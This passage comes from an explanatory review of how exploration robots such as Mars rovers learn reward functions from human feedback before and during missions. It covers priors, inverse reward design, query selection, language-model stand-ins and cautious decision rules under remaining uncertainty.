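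It may also help to tell the operator what a question is about. Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who answered ten questions per task. When an explanation named the feature the robot was unsure about, the robot learned a better reward and people found the questions easier to answer. With the standard method, their average workload rating fell from 24.7 to 17.6 out of 100. These participants may have kept considering the other features, unlike the simulated person whose answers stopped the learned reward from improving past a certain point. One participant said they liked balancing the features themselves. If the robot and operator share a numbered list of eight features, such an explanation would add three bits to a question.

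## What can be taught before the robot leaves?

Before launch, a robot's operators can spend months answering its questions, writing trial rewards and showing it good behaviour without using the link. What the robot learns becomes its prior at the start of the mission. Good teaching reduces the number of questions it has to send later, but bad teaching adds to them because the robot first has to unlearn the mistakes.

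In the last section, a robot needed at least 51 answers to learn eight weights from an operator who is right 90% of the time. If teaching on Earth has narrowed each weight to a quarter of its range, it has supplied 16 of the 26.6 bits the robot needs. The minimum then falls to 20 answers, well below the 36 that the eight-hour dive allows.

Suppose the teaching misled the robot, so that its prior puts the odds against the true reward at 729 to 1. A correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of the true reward by nine at best, so the robot needs at least three correct answers to reach even odds. If the prior gives the true reward a probability of zero, no answer can raise it, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it.

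### Demonstrations as a starting point

DemPref, the method that combines demonstrations with comparisons, builds its prior from the demonstrations. As *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* explains, the robot adds up the features of the demonstrated trajectories and gives more probability to weights under which the total scores well:

P(w | demonstrations) ∝ exp(β w·(φ(D₁) + φ(D₂) + …)) × P(w)

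Here D₁, D₂ and so on are the demonstrated trajectories, and β is again the person's reliability.

In simulation, a robot given one demonstration and ten comparisons learned the weights as accurately as a robot given only comparisons, which needed 30 in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 with a Fetch arm. One demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 comparisons. More demonstrations didn't always help. With the Fetch arm, the robot learned less accurately from three demonstrations than from one, though still more accurately than from none. Good demonstrations are hard to give on that task, and several poor ones made the robot confident in the wrong weights.

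Demonstrations sometimes misled the robot in a study with 15 people and a real Fetch arm. One version of the robot learned only from five demonstrations of reaching for a goal past an obstacle, and in several cases it gave too much weight to avoiding the obstacle. That did no harm in the scene where people had taught it, but in a test scene where the obstacle was closer to the robot, it didn't try to reach the goal. The version that learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons had much less of this problem.

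### The written reward as evidence

Every robot with a handwritten reward has had at least one lesson. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat that reward as evidence about what its designer wants, and they interpret it in the light of the environment for which the designer wrote it. Their method, inverse reward design, assumes that a designer tends to choose a proxy reward that leads to good behaviour in that training environment:

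P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β × true reward, under w, of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training)

In an invented example, a rover's test site has a short route over gravel, a long one over bedrock, and no ice. The engineer writes a reward that penalises gravel and has no term for ice, and the rover takes the long route. Under the true reward, the long route scores −2, and the short one scores −4 if gravel is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. With β = 1 and a choice between two proxies, one leading to each route, the engineer would pick the long-route proxy with probability 0.88 if gravel is harmful and 0.27 if it isn't. If the rover started at even odds, it now assigns a probability of 77% to gravel being harmful.

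The rover's belief about ice doesn't change, because neither route crossed ice. A rover that took the written reward literally would treat ice as harmless.

Computing this posterior exactly is hard, because the robot would have to plan a route for every proxy the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use approximations. In one, the robot works out what it would do in the training environment under the written reward, then learns as if someone had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

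"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and writes a reward for a training map that has dirt and grass but no lava. On the test map, a robot that follows the written reward drives straight through lava. A robot using inverse reward design can tell that its training gave it no information about lava, and drives around it. In another version, two sensors agree throughout training but disagree about some cells on the test map, where one indicates grass and the other indicates the target. The robot that follows the written reward heads for those cells, while the one using inverse reward design goes to a target that both sensors identify. In the hardest versions, the robot has no terrain labels, only raw measurements that vary with the terrain.

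The detour around lava also depends on a cautious planner. A robot that plans with average weights drives through lava if it considers a bonus for lava as likely as an equal penalty, because the two average to zero. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes cautious planning as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the weights the robot still considers possible.

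### One reward for each place

Ratner and colleagues extend inverse reward design to several environments. The designer writes a separate reward for each one, and that reward doesn't have to work anywhere else. The robot treats each reward as evidence about the same true weights and multiplies the factors together, as it does with answers to queries. A rover's designer could write one reward for a dry lake, another for a lava field and a third for a gravel plain.

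The researchers compared this with the usual practice of tuning one reward until it works everywhere. In one study, 30 people set sliders for five grid worlds. In another, 60 people tuned four weights for a robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Averaged over both studies, people who wrote separate rewards took 51.4% less time, and the robot's regret in new environments was 69.8% lower. They also rated the process as much easier, with the average rating in the grid study rising from 2.35 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale.

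Follow-up tests with a wider range of grid worlds found smaller gains, averaging 25.7% in time and 43.6% in regret. They also showed where the method helps most:

| What the researchers varied | Where separate rewards clearly helped | Where they helped less or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Terrains present in each environment, out of five | Three or four | Two or all five |
| Number of environments | Five, with less time and less regret | Three, seven or nine, with less regret but no clear saving of time |
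| How many rewards produce the right path | Many, so each environment is easy | Few, so each environment is hard on its own |

A mission team should therefore choose test sites that each contain most of the terrains but not all of them. But the participants had an advantage that scientists won't have, because the researchers showed them the desired path and they only had to find a reward that produced it. A science team would first have to agree on the path.

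### Why one test site is not enough

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave several rewards possible. If every layered rock at a test site sits on bedrock, for example, no lesson there can teach the rover whether the scientists want layered rock or bedrock. Lessons at a second site, where layered rock sits on sand, would show which they want.

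One machine teaching algorithm first picks environments that teach complementary lessons, then, within each, picks informative feedback that takes little effort to give. This led to substantially lower regret in new environments than spreading the same amount of feedback uniformly. In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the right reward chooses the lessons. It therefore suits the months before launch better than the mission itself, when the robot has to choose the questions.

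Larian and colleagues also compare forms of feedback, assuming that people make no mistakes. With only five pieces of feedback in one environment, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most, because each one implies that every action in it was at least as good as all the alternatives, whereas a comparison ranks only one pair of trajectories. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed the rewards most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops, because comparisons can also rank bad trajectories that nobody would demonstrate.

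This suggests using many comparisons before launch, when scientists have time for them. They can still begin with demonstrations, as advised, because a team with months to spare can give a few demonstrations and make hundreds of comparisons.

### Asking about second-best options

The ranking of bad options matters because the best option from training may not exist at the robot's destination. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a shopper who wants cheap flights but would pay $5 extra to avoid a stopover and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her software's reward until it picks a $7 nonstop flight, the best one available. She never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, and the software books one the next time.

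Their method finds the gap by having her choose between two rewards that both ignore stopovers. One would make the software book a $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but choosing the $8 one shows that she dislikes flying overnight. The method uses information gain to pick such questions. It can also fix most of the weights and let the designer set one or a few of the others with sliders and see how each setting changes the behaviour.

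Mindermann and colleagues tested this on flight shopping and map navigation, each with 20 features. Software answered 20 questions per run, and the researchers measured regret in 100 new environments. Even randomly chosen questions, each offering a few rewards to choose from, led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Questions chosen by information gain did substantially better than random ones. The learner learned more from the first question when it offered a larger set of rewards, but smaller sets were better later, once the learner had largely worked out the best behaviour in training and needed to learn about the rest.

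In another test, the true reward also depended on combinations of features. Questions about simple weighted sums were still enough to learn it, as long as the software's model of the reward allowed for such combinations. When the model assumed a weighted sum, its uncertainty fell but its regret stayed high. An engineer who sees the robot's uncertainty fall before launch therefore can't conclude that it has learned the right reward without testing it in environments held back from training.

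### Finding the places where a reward fails

Designers usually discover such failures by accident. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) proposes that the robot look for them. Each time the designer writes a reward, the robot updates its probabilities for what the true reward is. It then considers many possible environments and shows the designer the one where a new reward should teach it most. The designer revises the reward for that environment, and the process repeats. The robot has to plan a path under every reward in its sample for every candidate environment, which takes a lot of computation, but more computing time is available on Earth than on a rover.

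He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane. They compared it with picking environments at random and with picking the most crowded ones. With simulated designers, their method led to lower regret than either. It often picked roads that looked easy, and in one case the current reward made the car crash on a road with only two other vehicles.

Then 14 robotics experts from the researchers' institution designed rewards for four rounds with each method. Because there was no true reward to score these against, He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as crashing, leaving the road or stopping. Rewards designed with their method led to the fewest violations. But in some of the environments that the experts considered the clearest failures, the car broke none of the rules, for instance because it narrowly missed another car. A mission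 team that tests its rover against a checklist could overlook such failures.

For Mars, engineers could build the candidate environments from pictures and slope data taken from orbit. He and Dragan warn that the method works best when the candidates include everything the robot will meet. If its destination is very different from all of them, the robot can still fail in ways nobody anticipated.

### Sorting good lessons from poor ones

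Demonstrations seldom teach every feature equally well, because people can't attend to everything at once. Someone who shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but pay no attention to how close it passes to a person. A robot that builds its prior from such demonstrations treats both distances as intentional, and uses its first questions to correct what it wrongly inferred about distance from people.

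Merker and colleagues have the robot sort its features before it asks anything:

| Group | How the robot identifies it | Prior for its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | A variance test on the demonstrations | The estimate from the demonstrations |
| Poorly taught | The same test | Flat, so that all values are equally likely |
| Irrelevant | A language model judges that the feature doesn't matter for the task | Close to zero, and closer the more certain the model is |

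To build this prior, the robot fits a Gaussian, or bell curve, to the weights that the demonstrations make likely, then edits it one block at a time. It keeps the means and correlations of the well-taught weights, removes all information about the poorly taught ones and removes the correlations between the three groups. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty then concerns the poorly taught features, so a robot that chooses questions by information gain tends to ask about them without needing a special rule.

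The researchers simulated an arm that carries a utensil past a stove and a person, or a mug past a laptop and a person. The demonstrations neglected one or two of the features that mattered.

The new prior, the better starting estimate from the last section, beat the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, across 20 combinations of task and neglected features. The largest gap, 30.8%, came after four questions in the stove task, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. A version that corrected only the irrelevant features improved less. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from discarding misleading information from the demonstrations.

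If the robot mistakenly sorts a well-taught feature into the poorly taught group, it discards what it learned about that feature and starts with the feature's weight at zero. In the coffee task, this happened with the mug's height above the table, and the robot chose worse trajectories until the answers to its questions made up for the loss. On a narrow link, the robot would be using some of its few questions to relearn what it had already learned before launch.

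Each question can come with an explanation that names the poorly taught features. In simulation, these explanations worked about as well as no explanation when there were two such features. With only one, learning peaked after a few questions and then got worse, because the simulated person considered only that feature.

Such answers can even distort a weight that was taught well, because the model limits the length of the weight vector to 1. Say the true weights are 0.8 for avoiding the laptop, which the person taught well, and 0.6 for avoiding people. If one-sided answers push the second weight up to 0.9, the first can be at most 0.44. The robot then gives too little weight to avoiding the laptop, even though it has received no new information about laptops.

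In a study with 12 people, Merker and colleagues tested the old and new priors, each with and without explanations. The new prior improved the learned reward by about as much as the explanations did, and using both improved it by more than the two separate gains combined. The participants ranked the four versions but had no significant preference. The researchers gave the robot the correct sorting in every case, so the study doesn't show how people would fare with a missorted feature.

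A mission team could run the sorting while the scientists are still in the room, ask them about the poorly taught features, and use the link only for the gaps that remain. It could also ask for better demonstrations, though these can be tiring to give. In an earlier study by the same group, people who guided an arm by hand rated the physical demand at 31.7 out of 100, compared with 3.8 for people who answered comparisons. The difference in overall workload was smaller and not statistically significant.

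### What nobody has seen yet

People can't give a robot examples of something they haven't discovered. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. Choosing better questions doesn't help, because changing that feature's weight doesn't change the behaviour a candidate reward predicts in that environment.

Teaching can still help with discoveries indirectly. If a robot has learned eight familiar weights before launch, it can use all its questions for new ones. The dive's 36 answers can determine at most five weights, and all five could then be new. The prior for the new weights should be flat. Engineers who leave a term out of a reward in effect set its weight to zero and rule out every other value.

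When engineers add a feature during the mission, the robot doesn't have to start again. He and Dragan describe how to recompute the posterior with the extra weight, using all the rewards the designer has written so far. The old lessons may also contain information about the new feature, for example if a test site had layered rock that nobody thought to count. The team can find out only if it has kept the original pictures and maps, because the old feature values don't include layered rock.

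### Language models as teachers and stand-ins

A language model could supply a prior for features that nobody on the team has taught. Merker and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-5.2 to supply part of such a prior. They gave it a description of the task and asked it ten times whether each feature mattered. If most replies were negative, the robot assumed that the feature's weight was near zero. If all ten were negative, it held this assumption about as firmly as it held a typical well-taught weight.

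The model was instructed to count a feature as irrelevant whenever its importance was unclear. That works on a kitchen counter, where a sponge or a banana probably doesn't matter, but in exploration the unclear features may be the ones worth visiting. Suppose the prior gives well-taught weights a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model dismisses a feature in every response although its true weight is 0.5. The prior then makes the true value about 270,000 times less likely than zero. Even if each correct answer improves the odds ninefold, the robot needs six correct answers to overturn the mistake, which is a sixth of the questions allowed for the dive. It would be better to let the model suggest features to add, and to use a flat prior wherever it is unsure.

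Language models can also help select questions and make them easier to answer. MAPLE, a 2025 framework by Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein that Merker and colleagues cite, uses one for both.

Letting a model answer in the operator's place would be a larger step, and the evidence for it is indirect. Merker and colleagues' model only sorts features, and the answers in their simulations come from a program that contains the true weights. The vision-language model that planned two of Perseverance's drives found good routes by the engineers' criteria, but that doesn't show it could predict what a geologist would want from an unfamiliar rock.

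A stand-in that agreed with the operators 75% of the time would provide at most 0.19 bits per answer, compared with 0.53 from an operator who is right 90% of the time. Three of its answers would be worth slightly more than one of the operator's if its mistakes were independent, but they probably wouldn't be. A model that undervalues layered rock will do so in every picture, and a robot that treats a hundred such answers as independent evidence will become almost certain of the wrong value. The robot should therefore give the stand-in a lower β than the operators and limit how much its answers can change the prior in total.

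Where the stand-in model runs depends on whether the link or the scientists' time is the tighter limit. An underwater robot would have to carry it on board, because sending a photograph fills the link. For Mars rovers, the model could run on Earth, where it wouldn't have to fit a rover's slow processor. It could look through the roughly 2,000 photographs each rover can send in a day and choose the 60 most useful for the scientists to judge in their hour.

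Before launch, the team could give the model and the scientists the same few hundred questions about pictures from the test sites and measure how often their answers agree. That rate would apply only to similar pictures, so a picture that fits none of the robot's categories should still go to a person.

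## How should the robot act on what it still does not know?

When a robot has used up its questions, it usually still considers several rewards possible but must choose a plan anyway. Suppose a field of pale crust lies between a rover and its next site. The rover assigns 90% probability to a reward under which the scientists don't mind tracks across the crust, and 10% to one under which they want it intact. It can follow a known path around the crust, drive directly across it, or take a detour that touches only its edge.

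| Route | Reward if crossing is harmless (90%) | Reward if crossing is harmful (10%) | Expected reward | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known path | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 7 |
| Direct path | 12 | −20 | 8.8 | −20 | 25 |
| Detour | 9 | 2 | 8.3 | 2 | 3 |

A rover that maximises expected reward takes the direct path. One that prepares for the worst case takes the known path. One that minimises its largest regret takes the detour, which earns 3 less than the best route whichever reward is true.

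The value of a question also depends on which of the three rules the rover follows. With a perfect answer, the rover could take the direct path if crossing is harmless and the known path if it isn't, and would earn 11.3 on average. By Cohn's measure, the answer is worth 2.5 to a rover that maximises expected reward. It would also cut the largest regret from 3 to 0. But a worst-case rover is guaranteed 5 with or without the answer, so its rule gives it no reason to ask, even though the answer would raise its average reward by 6.3. A rover that drives by the worst case should therefore choose its questions by a different measure.

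### What each rule costs

Choosing the plan with the highest expected reward can go wrong if the robot's probabilities are inaccurate. In this example, the direct path is the best choice only while the chance of harm is below 12%. If misleading answers have led the rover to estimate a chance below 12% when it is really 30%, the rover still takes the direct path and earns 2.4 on average, less than half of what the known path earns. Much of the work on reward learning carries this risk. For example, Mindermann and colleagues plan with the average reward, as do Ratner and colleagues.

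The worst-case rule, by contrast, is too cautious. It ignores probabilities, so the rover would avoid the crust even if the chance of harm were one in a million. In an unfamiliar place, a robot can rarely rule out harm anywhere. If the known path might be harmful too, every route has a bad worst case, and under this rule the rover would stand still. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway.

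Minimising regret needs no probabilities, and it guarantees the operator that the detour will fall at most 3 short of the best route under either reward. But adding a route that the rover won't take can change its choice between the others. Suppose someone adds a fourth route, along which the rover photographs the crust without touching it. This earns 12 if the scientists want the crust intact and nothing if they don't care about it. The rover won't take the new route, because its largest regret is 12. However, the detour now falls 10 short of the best route if the scientists want the crust intact, so the rover switches to the known path, whose largest regret is still 7.

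The regret rule is also hard to compute. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses it to plan with a partly known reward, so people need to specify the reward only as precisely as a good plan requires. Regan and Boutilier describe the problem as theoretically intractable in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*. Keeping a list of the policies that could be best under some possible reward speeds up the calculation, but the list usually grows too long to help much. They add policies to the list and remove them while the person answers questions.

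Brown and colleagues propose a compromise. Their robot maximises

λ × expected reward + (1 − λ) × average reward over the worst outcomes

The second average is called conditional value at risk, and the engineer decides which share of outcomes it covers. If it covers the worst tenth, it equals the harmful column in the example. The rover then takes the known path when λ is below 0.48, the direct path when λ is above 0.98, and the detour for anything in between, so the engineer doesn't have to set λ precisely. Brown and colleagues would choose λ according to the stakes. A car should treat an unfamiliar object on the road as a hazard, while an unfamiliar floor pattern poses less risk to a vacuum cleaner. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions, which real robots have.

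*Query-Driven Adaptive Sampling* (Ayton, 2022) takes a similar approach to planning underwater and planetary exploration. It limits risk according to the reward, so the robot takes a risk only when the reward justifies it. Both methods need sound probabilities. For example, if the posterior assigns zero probability to harm, the compromise rule sends the rover straight across the crust.

### Changing only what the operator has allowed

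The robot in Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018) changes nothing in its surroundings without permission, rather than weighing harm against benefit. In the paper's example, the robot has to turn off a switch in an office. The quickest path would dirty a carpet. Every other path requires opening a door, and some also require moving a box.

The robot labels each thing it could change as allowed, forbidden or unknown. It treats the unknown things as forbidden and finds the best plan that changes only what is allowed. Answers to its questions can then only add to the plans it can choose from.

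To find out which permissions matter, the robot first plans as if it could change every unknown thing and notes what that plan would change. It then plans again with different combinations of those things forbidden, until no plan changes anything new. In the office, only the carpet, one door and two boxes are worth asking about. The robot never needs permission to move the third box or open one of the other doors, because no best plan involves them. A pruning rule lets it skip 11 of the 16 combinations of the four relevant things.

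The robot can then ask one question about up to k things at once. For each possible question, it assumes that an adversary picks a better plan needing at most k permissions, and that the operator would grant exactly those permissions. The regret is the value of the adversary's plan minus the value of the best plan the robot could follow after asking its own question. The robot asks the question with the smallest worst-case regret.

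In an invented example, a rover has a safe route worth 5. Crossing patch A would be worth 12, and crossing both B and C would be worth 14. The rover may ask about two patches.

| Question | Adversary's plan | Worst regret | Expected reward if each patch has an even chance of being allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Cross B and C | 14 − 5 = 9 | 8.5 |
| A and C | Cross B and C | 14 − 5 = 9 | 8.5 |
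| B and C | Cross A | 12 − 5 = 7 | 7.25 |

The rover asks about B and C, although the route across A needs only one permission and so is more likely to be open. Choosing by expected reward is better here if the engineers have reasonable estimates of what the operators will allow.

Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a 6-by-6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, varying the number k that the robot could ask about. Their algorithm always found a question as good as the best from an exhaustive search, and took much less time than that search as k grew. A greedy rule, which builds the question up from the plan with the most to gain, often did as well as the algorithm when k was small but fell behind as k rose. The gap was widest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. When it could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions worked well.

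This method suits a Mars rover better than most because it can ask about several things in one question, and the rover gets only one round of communication per sol. It also suits a slow processor, because a rushed search may produce a poor question, but the rover's safety depends only on the plan it follows afterwards. The weak point is the operator's reply, since a single mistaken "yes" lets the rover drive on the crust.

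Anand and Saisubramanian assume the opposite, that no action does damage until feedback shows otherwise. Their robot doesn't get stuck for lack of permission, but it can't avoid damage that nobody has told it about. For a rover that can't repair a broken crust, forbidding unknown changes is the better default.

### When no safe plan is known

In the 2018 experiments, the robot always had a path free of carpets. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops this assumption. The robot asks about one thing at a time until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. If none exists, it stops and tells the person.

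Suppose both routes out of a crater cross patch 1, and one also crosses patch 2 while the other crosses patch 3. Patch 1 has a 50% chance of being allowed, and the other two have 60% each. A robot that tries to confirm the most likely route starts with patch 2 or 3 and needs 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with patch 1, it needs only 1.7, because a "no" rules out both routes. The method therefore favours questions that bring the robot closer to either confirming a route or showing that none is allowed. In tests with 10 to 14 carpets, it asked nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy, which took about 41 seconds to compute each question when there were 14 carpets.

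The robot has to send these questions one at a time, which works on a dive but could take a rover several sols. The rover could instead send all three in one batch, but it would then need 1.3 more answers on average.

### Asking only above a calibrated level of uncertainty

More recent methods let the robot act alone when it is confident enough and ask when it isn't. But language models, which now do much of the planning in this research, are often confident and wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a guarantee.

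A language model proposes four next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a confidence score. Before deployment, the engineers collect about 400 situations for which they know the right option and record the score that option received. For a 90% success rate, they set a threshold that roughly nine tenths of the right options reached. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option above the threshold. It acts if exactly one remains and otherwise asks a person to choose.

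For example, if the threshold is 0.2, a robot that gives "photograph the rock" 0.5 and "drive on" 0.3 has to ask. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.1, it photographs the rock. In the experiments, robots reached their target success rates with 10% to 24% less help than other methods needed.

The guarantee holds if new situations resemble the calibration set and people answer correctly. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the first condition is less plausible for sequential decisions. Ren and colleagues deal with this by calibrating on whole sequences of steps. Exploration is harder because operators send the robot to find things that no calibration set contains.

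The guarantee also holds only if help is always available. If 2% of the 3,000 photographs from a dive fall into the uncertain group, the robot needs to ask 60 questions but can send only 36. The guarantee doesn't cover the other 24 cases, which the robot must handle alone. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold by whether complete tasks succeed, rather than single actions. Engineers could do the same by simulating whole dives with a limit of 36 questions and choosing the threshold that gives the best results.

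A robot may also understand the operator perfectly but be unable to do what they want. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) have a robot predict the outcomes of several movements and describe them in words. A vision-language model then picks the one that fits the instruction, or "none of the above". If several options pass the calibrated threshold, the robot asks for clarification. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to correct its movements. In ambiguous situations, this method did 30% better than uncalibrated methods. Nobody can take over the arm of a distant rover in time, but the rover could still use "none of the above" as a signal to abandon the plan.

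*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a monitor that could run without contact. It uses a few labels to mark out a region that should contain at least a chosen share, say 95%, of the states people would call unsafe. The guarantee only limits missed dangers. A monitor that raised the alarm in every state would satisfy it, so a mission team also has to measure false alarms.

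### Failures that the probabilities don't show

All these methods work with the rewards, features and answers the robot has. Four kinds of failure can occur without making the robot's probabilities look wrong. The fallbacks in the table are reasoned proposals that engineers would have to test.

| Failure | What the robot can notice on board | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | An image that fits none of its categories, or no acceptable option | Keep off, take pictures from a distance, ask at the next contact |
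| Changed mission goal | Nothing while it is out of contact | Trust old answers less as they age, and gather data that many goals could use |
| Misunderstood question | Nothing from a single answer, but perhaps a conflict between two | Put off anything it can't undo and send the intended plan for confirmation |
| Lost link | Overdue replies and missed contact windows | Keep to allowed routes, then return to where it last had contact |

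*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because the rug is not a feature in the robot's model. A cautious decision rule can't fix this, since none of the robot's candidate rewards penalises dirty rugs. Zhang and colleagues' robot would avoid dirtying the rug only if someone had listed the rug as something the robot could change. A new kind of rock may look unfamiliar, but a robot has no warning when the missing feature belongs to something that looks ordinary.

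A robot can allow for a changed goal by gradually moving its belief back toward where it started. Suppose the rover initially put the chance that crossing the crust was harmful at 50%, and the scientists' answers lowered it to 10%. If the engineers assume a 5% chance per sol that the goal has changed, the rover gives its original belief 5% of the weight in each sol's update. The chance of harm rises to 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 12% after one sol without contact and about 14% after two. At 12% the direct path and the detour are equally good, so from the second sol a rover that maximises expected reward takes the detour. Once contact resumes, it can repeat an old question. A different answer suggests that the goal has changed, though it could also be a mistake.

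Misunderstandings are harder to catch. If the rover asks whether the crust is "worth visiting", scientists who want pictures of it might say yes, and the rover might take this as permission to drive across. The answer fits one of the rover's possible rewards, so the rover becomes more confident instead of detecting the mistake. If both sides share a list of routes, the rover could reply with the number of the one it now intends to take. On Mars, though, waiting for confirmation takes another round of messages.

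A lost link is the easiest failure to detect. One missed relay pass may mean little, so the rover should wait until it has missed several before it reacts. It should then stop keeping options open for an answer that may never come. An underwater robot can surface and try a radio or satellite link, but that interrupts its work on the seabed.

### Is it safe to wait?

Researchers disagree about whether a robot may do nothing when it is unsure. Zhang and colleagues' 2018 method lets a robot follow its safe plan indefinitely and leave everything else until it has permission. In their 2020 paper, they note that a robot that stays in place breaks no rule but achieves nothing, so they require it to reach its goal or report that it can't. Brown and colleagues likewise count excessive caution as a failure. When Cohn, Durfee and Singh tested delayed answers, an agent that asked a question and waited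 for the answer did worse than one that never asked.

How long the robot can wait for an answer depends largely on what limits the mission. Curiosity has been on Mars for about 5,000 sols, so waiting one sol takes up a tiny part of its working life. On an eight-hour dive, sending one photograph and waiting a minute for the reply takes 3% of the mission, and the robot may need power to hold its position in a current. A lander with a few days of battery could lose a large part of its mission by waiting overnight.

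A robot that would otherwise be very cautious also gains more from waiting. Suppose the rover at the crust can get a perfect answer by waiting one sol, and a sol of driving is worth 4. The answer raises the average reward by 2.5 for a rover that would have taken the direct path, by 3 for one that would have taken the detour, and by 6.3 for one that would have taken the known path. Only the last of these, the worst-case rover, gains more than it loses by waiting, and it would lose overall if the answer took two sols. This calculation puts damage to the crust on the same scale as a sol of driving. If the damage is permanent and later missions would want to study the crust, the mission team may decide that no amount of driving makes up for it. The rover should then stay off the crust and use the known path until it has an answer.
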